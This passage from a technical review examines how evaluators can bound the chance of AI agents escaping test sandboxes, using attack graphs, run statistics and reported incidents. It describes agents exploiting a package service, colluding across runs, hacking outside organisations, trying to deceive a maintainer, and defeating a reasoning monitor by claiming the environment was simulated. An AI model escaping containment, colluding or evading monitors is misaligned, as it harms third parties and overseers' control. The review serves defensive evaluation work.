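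A failure can also lower the chance that later attempts succeed. If a crash leads the evaluators to stop the test and repair the sandbox, the next attempt may have no chance of success. Clearing the agent's memory and files between runs makes the attempts more independent, though they still share the same model and sandbox.

### Runs without an escape

Often the agent never escapes, and the evaluator has no successes from which to calculate a rate. Zero escapes in n runs doesn't mean that p is zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

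(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the escape probability is below about 1% per run. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. Willison quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found that six were involved in real-world incidents, or about one in 23,500. A test of 300 runs would have about a 1% chance of including an event that rare.

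The bound on escapes per run is also easy to mistake for a bound on escapes per attempt. Suppose the agent made only ten escape attempts in 300 runs, and all of them failed. The escape probability for a run of that kind is still below about 1%. But only the ten attempts tested the containment, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the 1% figure for a task that makes the agent try to escape in every run.

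SandboxEscapeBench shows how badly a bound can fail for a new model. Levels 4 and 5 contain five tasks, so with five runs at each, a model has 25 chances to escape. Opus 4.5 never did, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 11% for its average success rate on those tasks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved all five at least once, so its success rate over 25 runs was at least 20%, well above the bound. The calculation for Opus 4.5 was correct, but it applied only to that model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and Mythos Preview had 40 times as many.

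Changing any other condition can have the same effect. A software update can open a new path, a different task can give the agent a reason to look for one, and a better scaffold can help it use what it finds. After such a change, the evaluator must start counting clean runs from zero again unless there is good reason to think the change makes no difference. Switching to a weaker model might be such an exception, but a newer model in a series does not always escape more often than an older one, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

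## Attack graphs and security measures built for AI systems

An evaluator who knows how often an agent exploits each weakness still needs a graph to combine those rates, and MulVAL's original rules do not cover AI models. Since 2025, researchers have adapted attack graphs to software that contains AI agents, but nearly all of this work treats the agent as something an outsider might attack or misuse. Other researchers have assessed the environments where evaluators test agents, mostly without graphs or probabilities.

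### Extending MulVAL to AI agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents share a job. In their graphs, agents take the place of machines. The `hacl` fact, which in MulVAL links one machine to another, here records that one agent can pass information to another:

`hacl(citySelection, travelResearch, 'json', 'output2Input')`

In this example, one fact is that the agent that picks a city passes its output to the agent that researches the city. Other facts are which agent receives the user's request, which tools each agent has, which agents exchange data with the internet, which language model each agent runs on and which safeguards each agent lacks.

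MulVAL normally gets its list of known flaws from public vulnerability databases, but no standard catalogue existed for language models. Gandhi and colleagues started one with 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and their own attacks. Each record includes the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, if the source reports one. An attack that plants a malicious document among the files a small Llama 3 model consults succeeded in 64% of attempts. Unlike a CVSS score, this rate is measured on a specific model, but the database has barely more than one record per model version.

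The new rules work much like MulVAL's rules for moving between machines. In prompt injection, hostile instructions in a text take control of a model. An agent is open to this attack if it receives the user's input, its model has a flaw that allows the attack, and nothing filters the input. The attack can then spread to the next agent if that agent's model also has such a flaw.

ATAG calculates two kinds of score. The first is for a single agent:

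agent risk = impact × attack success rate

Impact is the number of connections the agent has with other agents. An agent with four connections and a 0.64 success rate scores 2.56, so the score is not a probability. The score also doesn't depend on what the connections carry. An agent that can send money gets the same score as one that can only check spelling if both have the same number of connections and the same success rate.

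The second score is for an attack path. Each flaw's starting score is its attack success rate. At each step, ATAG multiplies the scores of the step's conditions by each other and by the rule's score. If several rules lead to the same result, it uses the highest score. For example, if an attack has to pass through three agents, each with an attack success rate of 0.64, and every rule has a score of 1, the path scores 0.64³ ≈ 0.26.

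Using the highest score avoids counting a shared step several times, but it ignores the extra chances that alternative routes give an attacker. Two independent routes with a 0.5 chance each give a 0.75 chance overall, but ATAG would report 0.5. Multiplying along the path is a bigger problem, because it assumes that the agents fail independently. In both of Gandhi and colleagues' case studies, every agent runs on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so an instruction that deceives the first agent may well deceive the others. If so, the chance in the three-agent example would be closer to 0.64 than to 0.26.

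The first case study is a trip planner with three agents that work in sequence. Hostile text in the request causes the planner to send a traveller to a dangerous place. The second case study is an email assistant in which one agent directs four others, and hostile emails cause it to send confidential information to the attacker. Gandhi and colleagues carried out both attacks, and ATAG's graphs included all the steps. The paper gives no risk scores for either case.

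Gandhi and colleagues had also written the rules with these two attacks in mind, and one rule applies only to agents that fetch mail. The case studies therefore show that MulVAL's language can describe attacks on agents, but not that ATAG would find an attack its designers hadn't thought of. The researchers leave larger applications to future work.

ATAG's main limitation for containment is that it models an outsider who attacks through an agent, whereas an escaping agent is itself the attacker and starts on the inside. MulVAL can represent an attacker who starts inside, but ATAG's added rules describe how someone deceives an agent, not what a capable agent could do with a flaw in its container or an open egress path. The rules would be useful for one kind of escape, in which a hostile web page tells an agent with internet access to leave its sandbox.

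### Attack–defence trees

An attack–defence tree has the attacker's goal at its root, the steps towards it on the branches, and defences attached to the steps they hinder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents such trees for a representative healthcare assistant, in which a language model works with patient records and outside tools. The attacker's goal is to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records or make the service unavailable.

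The trees combine ordinary break-ins, attacks on the model itself and attacks through prompts. They use AND and OR as MulVAL does, plus a "sequential AND" for steps that must happen in order. For example, an attacker must gain control of what the model reads before injecting a prompt. A defence makes a step harder instead of removing it, which is more realistic than assuming a fix always works.

Nagaraja and Bahsi found that the three types of attack often converged on a few dominant paths that passed through the same points in the system. Defences at those points made the paths considerably harder to exploit. This finding is useful for deciding where to put defences, but it is based on CVSS exploitability scores. When a step had no CVE, they stated an assumption and scored that instead. Their results are therefore open to the same objections as other CVSS-based probabilities, and Nagaraja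 and Bahsi use the results only to compare sets of defences.

Trees of this kind need less information than MulVAL. A designer can draw one before there is a system to scan. An evaluator could draw one while still choosing between sandbox designs, but would have to think of every branch, since no program derives the branches from facts about the system.

### Graphs for auditing agents

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM for reconstructing an attack after it has happened. BOM stands for "bill of materials", a list of the parts in a product. The graph has two layers. One contains the agent's lasting parts, such as its model, tools, code and long-term memory. The other contains what happened during a run, including the agent's goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, that a specific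 memory entry led to a specific command.

With Agent-BOM, an auditor starts from a suspicious event, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the path against a set of rules. Li and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, with GPT-5 as the model. Agent-BOM reconstructed all four of the attacks they staged, which together covered ten risks on a public list by OWASP, a software security organisation. In one attack, a harmful instruction that entered the agent's memory in one session led the agent to delete its own files in a later one.

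Four staged attacks are too few to show how often the method would miss something, and Li and colleagues note that missing logs leave paths incomplete. The graph also contains no probabilities. But unlike MulVAL's graphs, it records why an agent took a step. After an escape, this could help evaluators tell whether the agent was following its task, obeying instructions in a hostile text or pursuing some other goal.

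*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that looks for attacks on AI agents before they happen. The tool reads an agent's code and builds a graph of its components, showing how they call each other and exchange data. It attaches known or suspected weaknesses to the components and treats the agent's safeguards as obstacles. It then uses the graph to find paths from an input to a dangerous operation, such as running code. Finally, it runs the agent with a test input for each path to see whether the attack works.

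Lv and colleagues tried AgentLens on five popular open-source agents for writing software:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack paths derived, per agent | 14 |
| Vulnerabilities confirmed by running the agent, per agent | 8.8 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities in total | 44 |
| Vulnerabilities with a CVE so far | 12 |
| Average time per agent | 40 minutes |

In Langflow, another program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, while an earlier testing tool found 3 and a tool that only reads code found none.

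The ratio of confirmed vulnerabilities to paths, 63%, is rare evidence of how often the paths in an attack graph are real. It suggests that an evaluator who treated every path as open would overestimate the risk. But it doesn't show how many real paths were missing from the graph. It also isn't a step probability, because it measures the share of paths that worked rather than how often each one works.

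Flaws in an agent's own software also matter when the agent is the attacker. AISI warns that a sandboxed agent might in future use injection attacks to try to reach the code of the program outside the sandbox that passes on its commands. A successful attack would bypass the sandbox, so an attack graph of an evaluation environment should include the evaluators' own software.

### Grading a sandbox

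Work on the environment itself mostly examines what evidence evaluators have that it is secure. Singh and colleagues define 15 dimensions for judging a sandbox, including containment, how well the sandbox records what happens, whether others can repeat the experiment, and whether the evaluators have tested the sandbox with deliberate attacks. Each dimension gets a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent, and unclear evidence counts as absent.

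A claim about safety usually depends on several dimensions, and Singh and colleagues limit it to the lowest grade among those it needs:

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension d that the claim D needs

Here e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and L(D) is the strongest grade the claim can have. In one example, an agent completes many tasks with simulated websites and tools, and someone concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The runs are well recorded and others can repeat them. But nothing in the experiment shows that the permission controls would hold with real accounts, so evidence of containment is absent, and support for the claim is therefore absent too. The evaluators can still claim that the agent completed the tasks in the sandbox.

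This rule stops evaluators from using good results on one dimension to hide a gap in another, which a numerical average could easily do. Singh and colleagues chose grades because they thought numbers would imply more precision than the evidence usually supports, and they say that the rule gives no probability of safety. The rule also doesn't account for how doubts add up. If a claim depends on four independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. But if 90% earns a "strong" grade, the lowest grade is still "strong". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong grades on every dimension don't prove the claim as a whole.

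A strong grade for containment requires a boundary that evaluators have tested and a tested way to intervene. The documents used to judge containment include a network diagram, firewall rules and records of who has access to what. MulVAL needs much the same information to generate an attack graph, so an evaluator who has prepared for this kind of review has already done much of the work of describing the environment.

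Singh and colleagues also consider attacks that corrupt the evidence. If an agent can alter its logs, or if the logs leave out some network traffic, an escape may look like a clean run. Any bound calculated from clean runs is then worthless. An evaluator therefore has to check whether an attack that defeats the sandbox would also defeat the monitoring, since controls that share credentials or a clock can fail together.

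### Practical guidance on isolation

AISI's guidance from August 2025 gives evaluators a simpler way to describe a sandbox. It classifies isolation on three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model has, and whether it can run code
- **Host:** how well the sandbox keeps the model from taking over the computer it runs on
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet

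In an attack graph, the first axis determines where the agent starts, the second covers steps up to the host and the third covers steps to other machines. The axes help evaluators notice when a sandbox is strong in one respect and weak in another, such as a virtual machine with unrestricted internet access. AISI leaves the choice of isolation to technical leads and the senior staff responsible for each evaluation. At the time, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident.

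METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, builds some of these choices into Hawk, its system for running tests. In Hawk's documentation, METR tells evaluators setting up a restricted sandbox to list each permitted internet host by its exact name. An explicit list limits the egress paths and is much easier to turn into facts for an attack graph than a general instruction to keep the agent offline. According to the documentation, Hawk also keeps the credentials for calling the model in a separate, trusted program that the agent can't access.

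But a restriction may not hold in practice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the computers they run on. One of those papers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects and found that between 69% and almost 99% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type. These figures don't apply directly to evaluation environments, which specialists may configure more carefully, but an evaluator who relies on such a list should assume that a capable agent will get past it.

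Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and access controls with one another on a shared benchmark. Without such comparisons, an evaluator has little basis for giving one design a lower step probability than another. Every enforcement method in the review assumes that the person who writes the policy is honest. None deals with mistakes in the policy itself, which account for many of the misconfigurations that matter for containment.

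### A stated bound on escape

In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) comes closest to asking for an escape probability. Siddik argues that a claim about isolation means little unless evaluators state the configuration they tested, the agent's tools and privileges, the permitted egress paths and the threat model (the attacker they have in mind). Siddik adds that they should give a "measured or justified" bound on escape for that setting.

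Evaluators can get a measured bound from repeated runs. A justified bound has to come from an argument about the environment, which an attack graph could supply. Siddik doesn't explain how to calculate either bound. The list also leaves out effort, which evaluators would have to include in the threat model.

Siddik considers two sets of real incidents and concludes that they provide neither an escape probability nor an incident rate. The review therefore recommends that, before a run, evaluators list and test every egress path, record which targets the agent may attack, limit its credentials to those targets and make sure that someone can stop the test. These steps would also improve an attack graph, since testing an egress path is far more reliable than copying it from a configuration file. Siddik warns that nobody has measured how much each precaution helps.

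### What formal verification can add

Formal verification can justify a very strong bound on part of an environment. One method uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For example, an engineer can describe a firewall's rules to the solver and have it search for a message that could travel from the sandbox to a forbidden address. If there is none, the result holds for every possible message.

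MulVAL takes it as given that one machine can't reach another and works out what follows. A solver can complement the attack graph by checking whether the firewall's rules prevent the connection. If they do, the evaluator can set the probability of that step to zero, provided that the firewall itself has no flaws and is running the rules the solver checked.

An agent may still escape by other paths after the firewall is fixed. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of escaping through a badly written firewall rule and an independent 2% chance of escaping through a service that evaluators permit. Its total chance of escape is about 4.9%. Correcting the firewall rules and proving them sound reduces this to 2%, and more work on the firewall can't reduce it further.

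Siddik considers verification useful in restricted settings but not for agents with an open-ended set of tools. If an agent can install software or pick up a new credential during a run, the environment may no longer be the one the engineer verified. An attack graph built before the run has the same problem.

### No published escape probability from an attack graph

None of the works described here uses an attack graph to calculate an escape probability for an environment in which evaluators test AI agents. Many of the necessary parts exist separately:

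| Part of the calculation | What researchers have published | What these works lack |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for attack steps | MulVAL's rules for networks, with extensions for containers, cloud computing and attacks on agents | A tested set of rules for an agent that starts inside a sandbox |
| Facts about the environment | Lists of what evaluators should document, and software that sets explicit network limits | A real evaluation environment described in a form that an attack graph program can read |
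| Chance that a weakness exists | Records of past flaws, and the share of command lists open to a bypass | Rates of misconfiguration in evaluation environments |
| Chance that an agent exploits it | Success rates for container escapes and known software flaws | Enough runs for each weakness, and comparable rates for virtual machines |
| Check against results | The share of AgentLens's paths that led to a confirmed vulnerability | A comparison of predicted escape probabilities with actual escapes |

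Some evaluators may have made such a calculation privately. They would have good reason not to publish a detailed attack graph of an environment still in use, because it would help anyone trying to break in and could help an agent that found a copy. They could still publish the method and the resulting bound, or a full graph of an environment they no longer use.

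## Comparing predictions with real attacks and escapes

Researchers can test an attack graph's accuracy by having people attack the network it describes and comparing the results with its predictions. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) did this for the attack graph tool MulVAL in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. In the closest earlier study, researchers ran MulVAL several times on seven servers and checked that its results changed when the servers changed, but nobody attacked the servers.

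### A field test of MulVAL

The test took place in November 2012 on more than a thousand virtual machines. Sommestad and Sandström monitored 199 of them, which belonged to eight fictitious organisations. These ranged from organisations with a few computers to ones with several networks separated by firewalls. The machines ran Windows or Linux with ordinary office software, much of it badly out of date so that the attackers would have enough to do. Scripts imitated employees by browsing websites and sending emails. They followed the recorded habits of 17 people, except that they clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

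Two teams of specialists, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the armed forces, had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the networks. They used only publicly available tools and publicly known attacks. They logged 134 attempts to break in and compromised 40 machines, gaining root or equivalent privileges on each.

MulVAL got its facts in the way its designers recommend. A commercial scanner called Nexpose listed the flaws on each machine, and the firewall settings showed which machines could communicate. Sommestad and Sandström also marked the scripted employees as careless users. From these facts, MulVAL derived 495,360 attack paths. For each machine, they compared its prediction of whether an outsider could get root with what the teams achieved:

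| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can get root | 80 | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Attacker cannot get root | 119 | 34 | 85 | 29% |
| **Total** | **199** | **40** | **159** | **20%** |

MulVAL classed 80 machines as vulnerable, but only 6 (15%) of the 40 successful attacks were on those machines. A random selection of 80 machines would have included about 16. The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had classed as safe as one it had classed as vulnerable.

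### Why the predictions failed

The scanner caused part of the problem. In all 34 missed cases, the attackers used a flaw that the scanner had not reported, and in 24 of those cases it was the same Windows flaw. That flaw explains most of why "safe" machines were taken over more often than "vulnerable" ones. If those 24 machines are excluded, the attackers took over 10 of the remaining 95 "safe" machines. That is 11%, close to the 8% for "vulnerable" machines, so the predictions look uninformative rather than backwards.

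Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws to MulVAL's input facts by hand, but MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 attacks. It treated every network flaw as giving an unspecified user's access and only local flaws as giving root access, but the flaws the attackers used gave root access directly. With this corrected too, MulVAL predicted all 40 attacks according to the paper's results section, or all but one according to its conclusion.

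A tool can easily predict every successful attack if it also predicts many that never happen. When Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access, not only root, MulVAL with the added flaws again predicted all 40 attacks. But it also flagged the vast majority of the machines the teams had not taken over.

The 74 false alarms in the original test are hard to interpret because an attack that nobody completed in two days may still be possible. On these machines, the teams often guessed passwords, emailed malware or attacked web applications, and rarely tried a reliable attack from MulVAL's paths. Sometimes they scanned a machine and found nothing worth trying. With more time or different attackers, some of the 74 predictions might have been right.

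Sommestad and Sandström argue that although the test may have really measured the scanner, anyone who uses attack graphs as recommended will have the same problem, because researchers recommend them partly on the grounds that a scanner can supply the facts automatically. They cite an earlier study in which scanners detected only about half the flaws in a network. MulVAL also shows which attacks are possible, not which are likely. That could explain the false alarms, but not the 34 machines that attackers compromised after MulVAL had found no way to get root on them.

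The result is still less solid than 199 machines would suggest, because the machines came from 88 templates and one flaw accounts for more than half of the attackers' successes. The data also come from a single exercise with two teams, one scanner and unusually vulnerable machines. Sommestad and Sandström urge caution in interpreting the result and recommend more tests. In the meantime, they recommend lower expectations of attack graphs as a practical tool.

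### What the test means for probabilities

The test covered only yes-or-no predictions, but its results are also relevant to probability estimates. A calculation on MulVAL's graph would have put the attackers' probability of getting root at zero for each of 119 machines, but they got root on 29% of them. Better step probabilities could not have prevented this error, because the graph was missing the steps the attackers used.

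To test the probabilities themselves, researchers would have to check their calibration. For example, about 20% of the machines with a predicted 20% chance of compromise should be compromised. This takes many attacks on many machines, which is expensive if people carry out the attacks. AI agents make this more practical because evaluators can run the same agent against the same network hundreds of times and compare the results with probabilities calculated in advance.

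Two later comparisons are narrower. The test of AgentLens could not reveal attack paths the tool had missed, and the researchers who reconstructed the attack on Ukraine's power grid already knew how it had unfolded.

### Unknown flaws in a permitted service

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an evaluation environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to its technical report, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, because many tasks require installing software.

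Agents escaped mainly through this package service, in which they found at least two previously unknown flaws. Many workloads also shared one credential for the service, so agents in runs that were meant to be separate could leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. Later, agents used a publicly known flaw in an operating system kernel to gain more control over OpenAI's own infrastructure.

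By late May, agents in training runs had already reached the internet through the same service. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began escaping through a different unknown flaw in the same service.

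To predict this escape, an attack graph would have needed several types of element:

| Element | Can MulVAL represent it? | Could evaluators have known about it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from the sandbox to the package service | Yes | Yes |
| The package service's own route to the internet | Yes | Probably |
| One credential for many workloads | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown flaws in the package service | As invented flaws | Only by assuming that they exist |
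| Newly published kernel flaw | Yes | Yes, with a recent scan |
| Keys left behind by earlier agents | Yes | Only by inspecting the service after each run |
| Cooperation between separate runs | Only by treating the runs as one attacker | Yes, from the messages in May |

A graph of known flaws would probably have shown no way out. MulVAL's hypothetical analysis, which adds made-up flaws to the graph, could have found a route. A single flaw in the package service was enough to connect the sandbox to the internet, so k, the minimum number of unknown flaws an attacker needs under k-zero day safety, was at most 1. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed one route but left k unchanged, because the agents could still reach the service and one more flaw in it would be enough.

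This is easier to see in hindsight. The same analysis would have flagged every other permitted service with a route to the outside, and evaluators would still have had to judge which ones an agent was likely to break.

MulVAL also leaves out monitors that might stop an escape. The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An estimate that ignores monitoring can therefore be too high when someone is watching and can stop the test.

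### Agents that work together

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, although OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

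The agents shared tools and divided the work. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that gave the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

An attack graph usually represents one attacker with one starting point. Here, an evaluator would have had to treat hundreds of runs as a single attacker with hundreds of starting points and far more tokens. Communication also changes how much damage one success can do. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%, and on average one agent gets out. If the first to succeed tells the others, the chance of an escape is the same, but hundreds of agents may get out.

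The task affected how hard the agents tried. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the discussion. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in at least one case more than 100-fold. A graph of the network would be the same in all these cases, so an evaluator has to account for the differences in the separate factor for whether the agent tries to escape.

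### A false fact about the network

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents, in six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and then broke into a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The agents did not need an unknown flaw to get out, and once outside they relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

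Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, all in tests from the same partner.

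An attack graph would probably have missed all four. Its input would have wrongly stated that the test machines could not reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed this. MulVAL would then have found no path to the outside, and any escape probability calculated from its graph would have been zero.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by taking the facts from the network itself, as Sommestad and Sandström did with their firewall settings, instead of from a description of how the network is supposed to work. But this may still miss some routes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during its task, so a complete graph would also have had to include those credentials.

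The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic call for different remedies. OpenAI knew that its agents could reach the package service but did not know about its flaws, so a better estimate of unknown flaws would have helped. That estimate would not have helped at Anthropic, because the description of the network was wrong.

Evaluators can account for errors in the network description by assigning probabilities to the facts in it. Suppose an attack graph gives a 0.1% probability of escape through unknown flaws. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the supposedly offline environment is online, and that the agent would use the connection half the time if it were. This possible mistake adds about 1 percentage point to the estimate, ten times as much as the unknown flaws. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox is an easy way to remove much of this risk. Anthropic concludes that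 carefully checking every internet access path before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

In July, Anthropic said that the models had believed they were in a simulation and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers showed Mythos 5 its observations from the incident one at a time, it classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

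An agent's reasoning that its environment is simulated can defeat both its own restraint and a monitor that reads that reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the agent's claim that the environment was simulated. The agent's restraint and the monitor were therefore not independent barriers, even though they were separate systems.

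### Agents with permission to use the internet

The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute involved neither an unknown flaw in the sandbox nor a false fact about the network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and its own account confirms that they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The test covered seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
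|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

An accurate attack graph would have shown the path to the internet, but AISI already knew about that path and had allowed it. The problem was how the agents used their access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer into approving malicious code. A model of machines and firewalls does not normally include such a step. The step's probability would also be hard to estimate, since the attempt failed only because a person noticed something wrong.

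These runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind.

### Why incidents divided by runs do not give an escape probability

It is tempting to turn these reports into rates:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review: 6 of 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
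| Anthropic's wider search: 7 runs in about 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's test: 10 of 122 runs | About 1 in 12 |

The AISI figure does not measure escapes, because the agents had permission to use the internet. The two Anthropic figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, although six of the seven runs are the same. The wider search included many transcripts from ordinary tasks, in which an agent had little reason to attack anything. Including these transcripts makes the overall rate much lower, but it does not make any cybersecurity test safer.

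A useful rate would count only runs with a similar environment, agent, task and amount of effort. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it thought Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but it doesn't state how many had an open connection. If 1,000 did, the six runs represent a rate of 0.6%, and if 60 did, the rate is 10%. An evaluator who knows the connection is open needs this rate. An evaluator who is unsure also needs the probability that it is open.

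The number of escapes is also uncertain. Anthropic counted only cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, so its count would omit an agent that escaped to the internet but did nothing harmful there. The January incident went unnoticed until August. At OpenAI, the count could be one incident, the 700 agents that joined the attack or the 1,200 that exchanged messages. None of these counts includes the agents that had reached the internet in May. According to researchers cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, OpenAI's agents also used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

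Shared causes also make the counts less informative. Suppose an evaluator had predicted an escape probability of one in a million per run. The expected number of escapes in 141,006 runs would be 0.14. If Anthropic's first three incidents were independent, the chance of seeing at least three would be about 1 in 2,400, which would be strong evidence that the prediction was too low. But all three happened in environments from the same partner. If one mistake caused all three, they are closer to a single event, and the chance of at least one event is about 13%, which is too high to rule out the prediction.

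A single incident can also be unrepresentative. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

Organisations that report incidents are not a random sample, because an organisation that never searches its records has nothing to report. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Combining METR's runs with Anthropic's would give a lower incident rate than Anthropic's alone, but that rate would not describe either organisation's environment. Siddik notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic reports don't establish a common technical cause, which is another reason not to combine them.

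Finally, a rate measured on an older agent may not apply to a new one. In a simulation of its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these percentages are probably too high because the test tries to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is large. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognise that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

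### Weaknesses that matter in combination

The OpenAI incident is also a good argument for using attack graphs. OpenAI warns that agents can link flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that an assessor may miss when examining each weakness separately. Phillips and Swiler proposed attack graphs in 1998 for much the same reason.

Each part of OpenAI's environment had a sensible purpose. The internal service let agents install the software packages they needed without connecting directly to the internet, and the shared credential gave them access to that service. But together, these choices put one complex program between thousands of agents and the internet, and gave the agents a place to share what they learned. A graph that traces connections through intermediate machines would have shown how much depended on this program.

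OpenAI's plans since the incident rely on similar reasoning. They prohibit high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another system, except for a restricted service that stores copies of web pages. To check this rule, engineers have to follow chains of connections, which MulVAL does automatically. OpenAI also wants several independent controls for each security goal, and an attack graph can help by showing where two controls depend on the same service or credential.

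The graph would have to stay up to date. OpenAI points out that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, and it plans to have its own models test the environment regularly. In such a test, an agent may find a connection that nobody recorded, and adding it to the graph can then show what else it makes possible.

However, people may not notice the right path even when the graph contains it. MulVAL produced almost half a million paths for the networks in the Swedish test, far more than anyone could read. Sommestad and Sandström suggest that ranking the paths, for example by probability, might make the output more useful, and they recommend testing this. People may also let a test continue after a clear warning. In June, OpenAI's staff did so after tracing an alert to agents that were misusing the package service.
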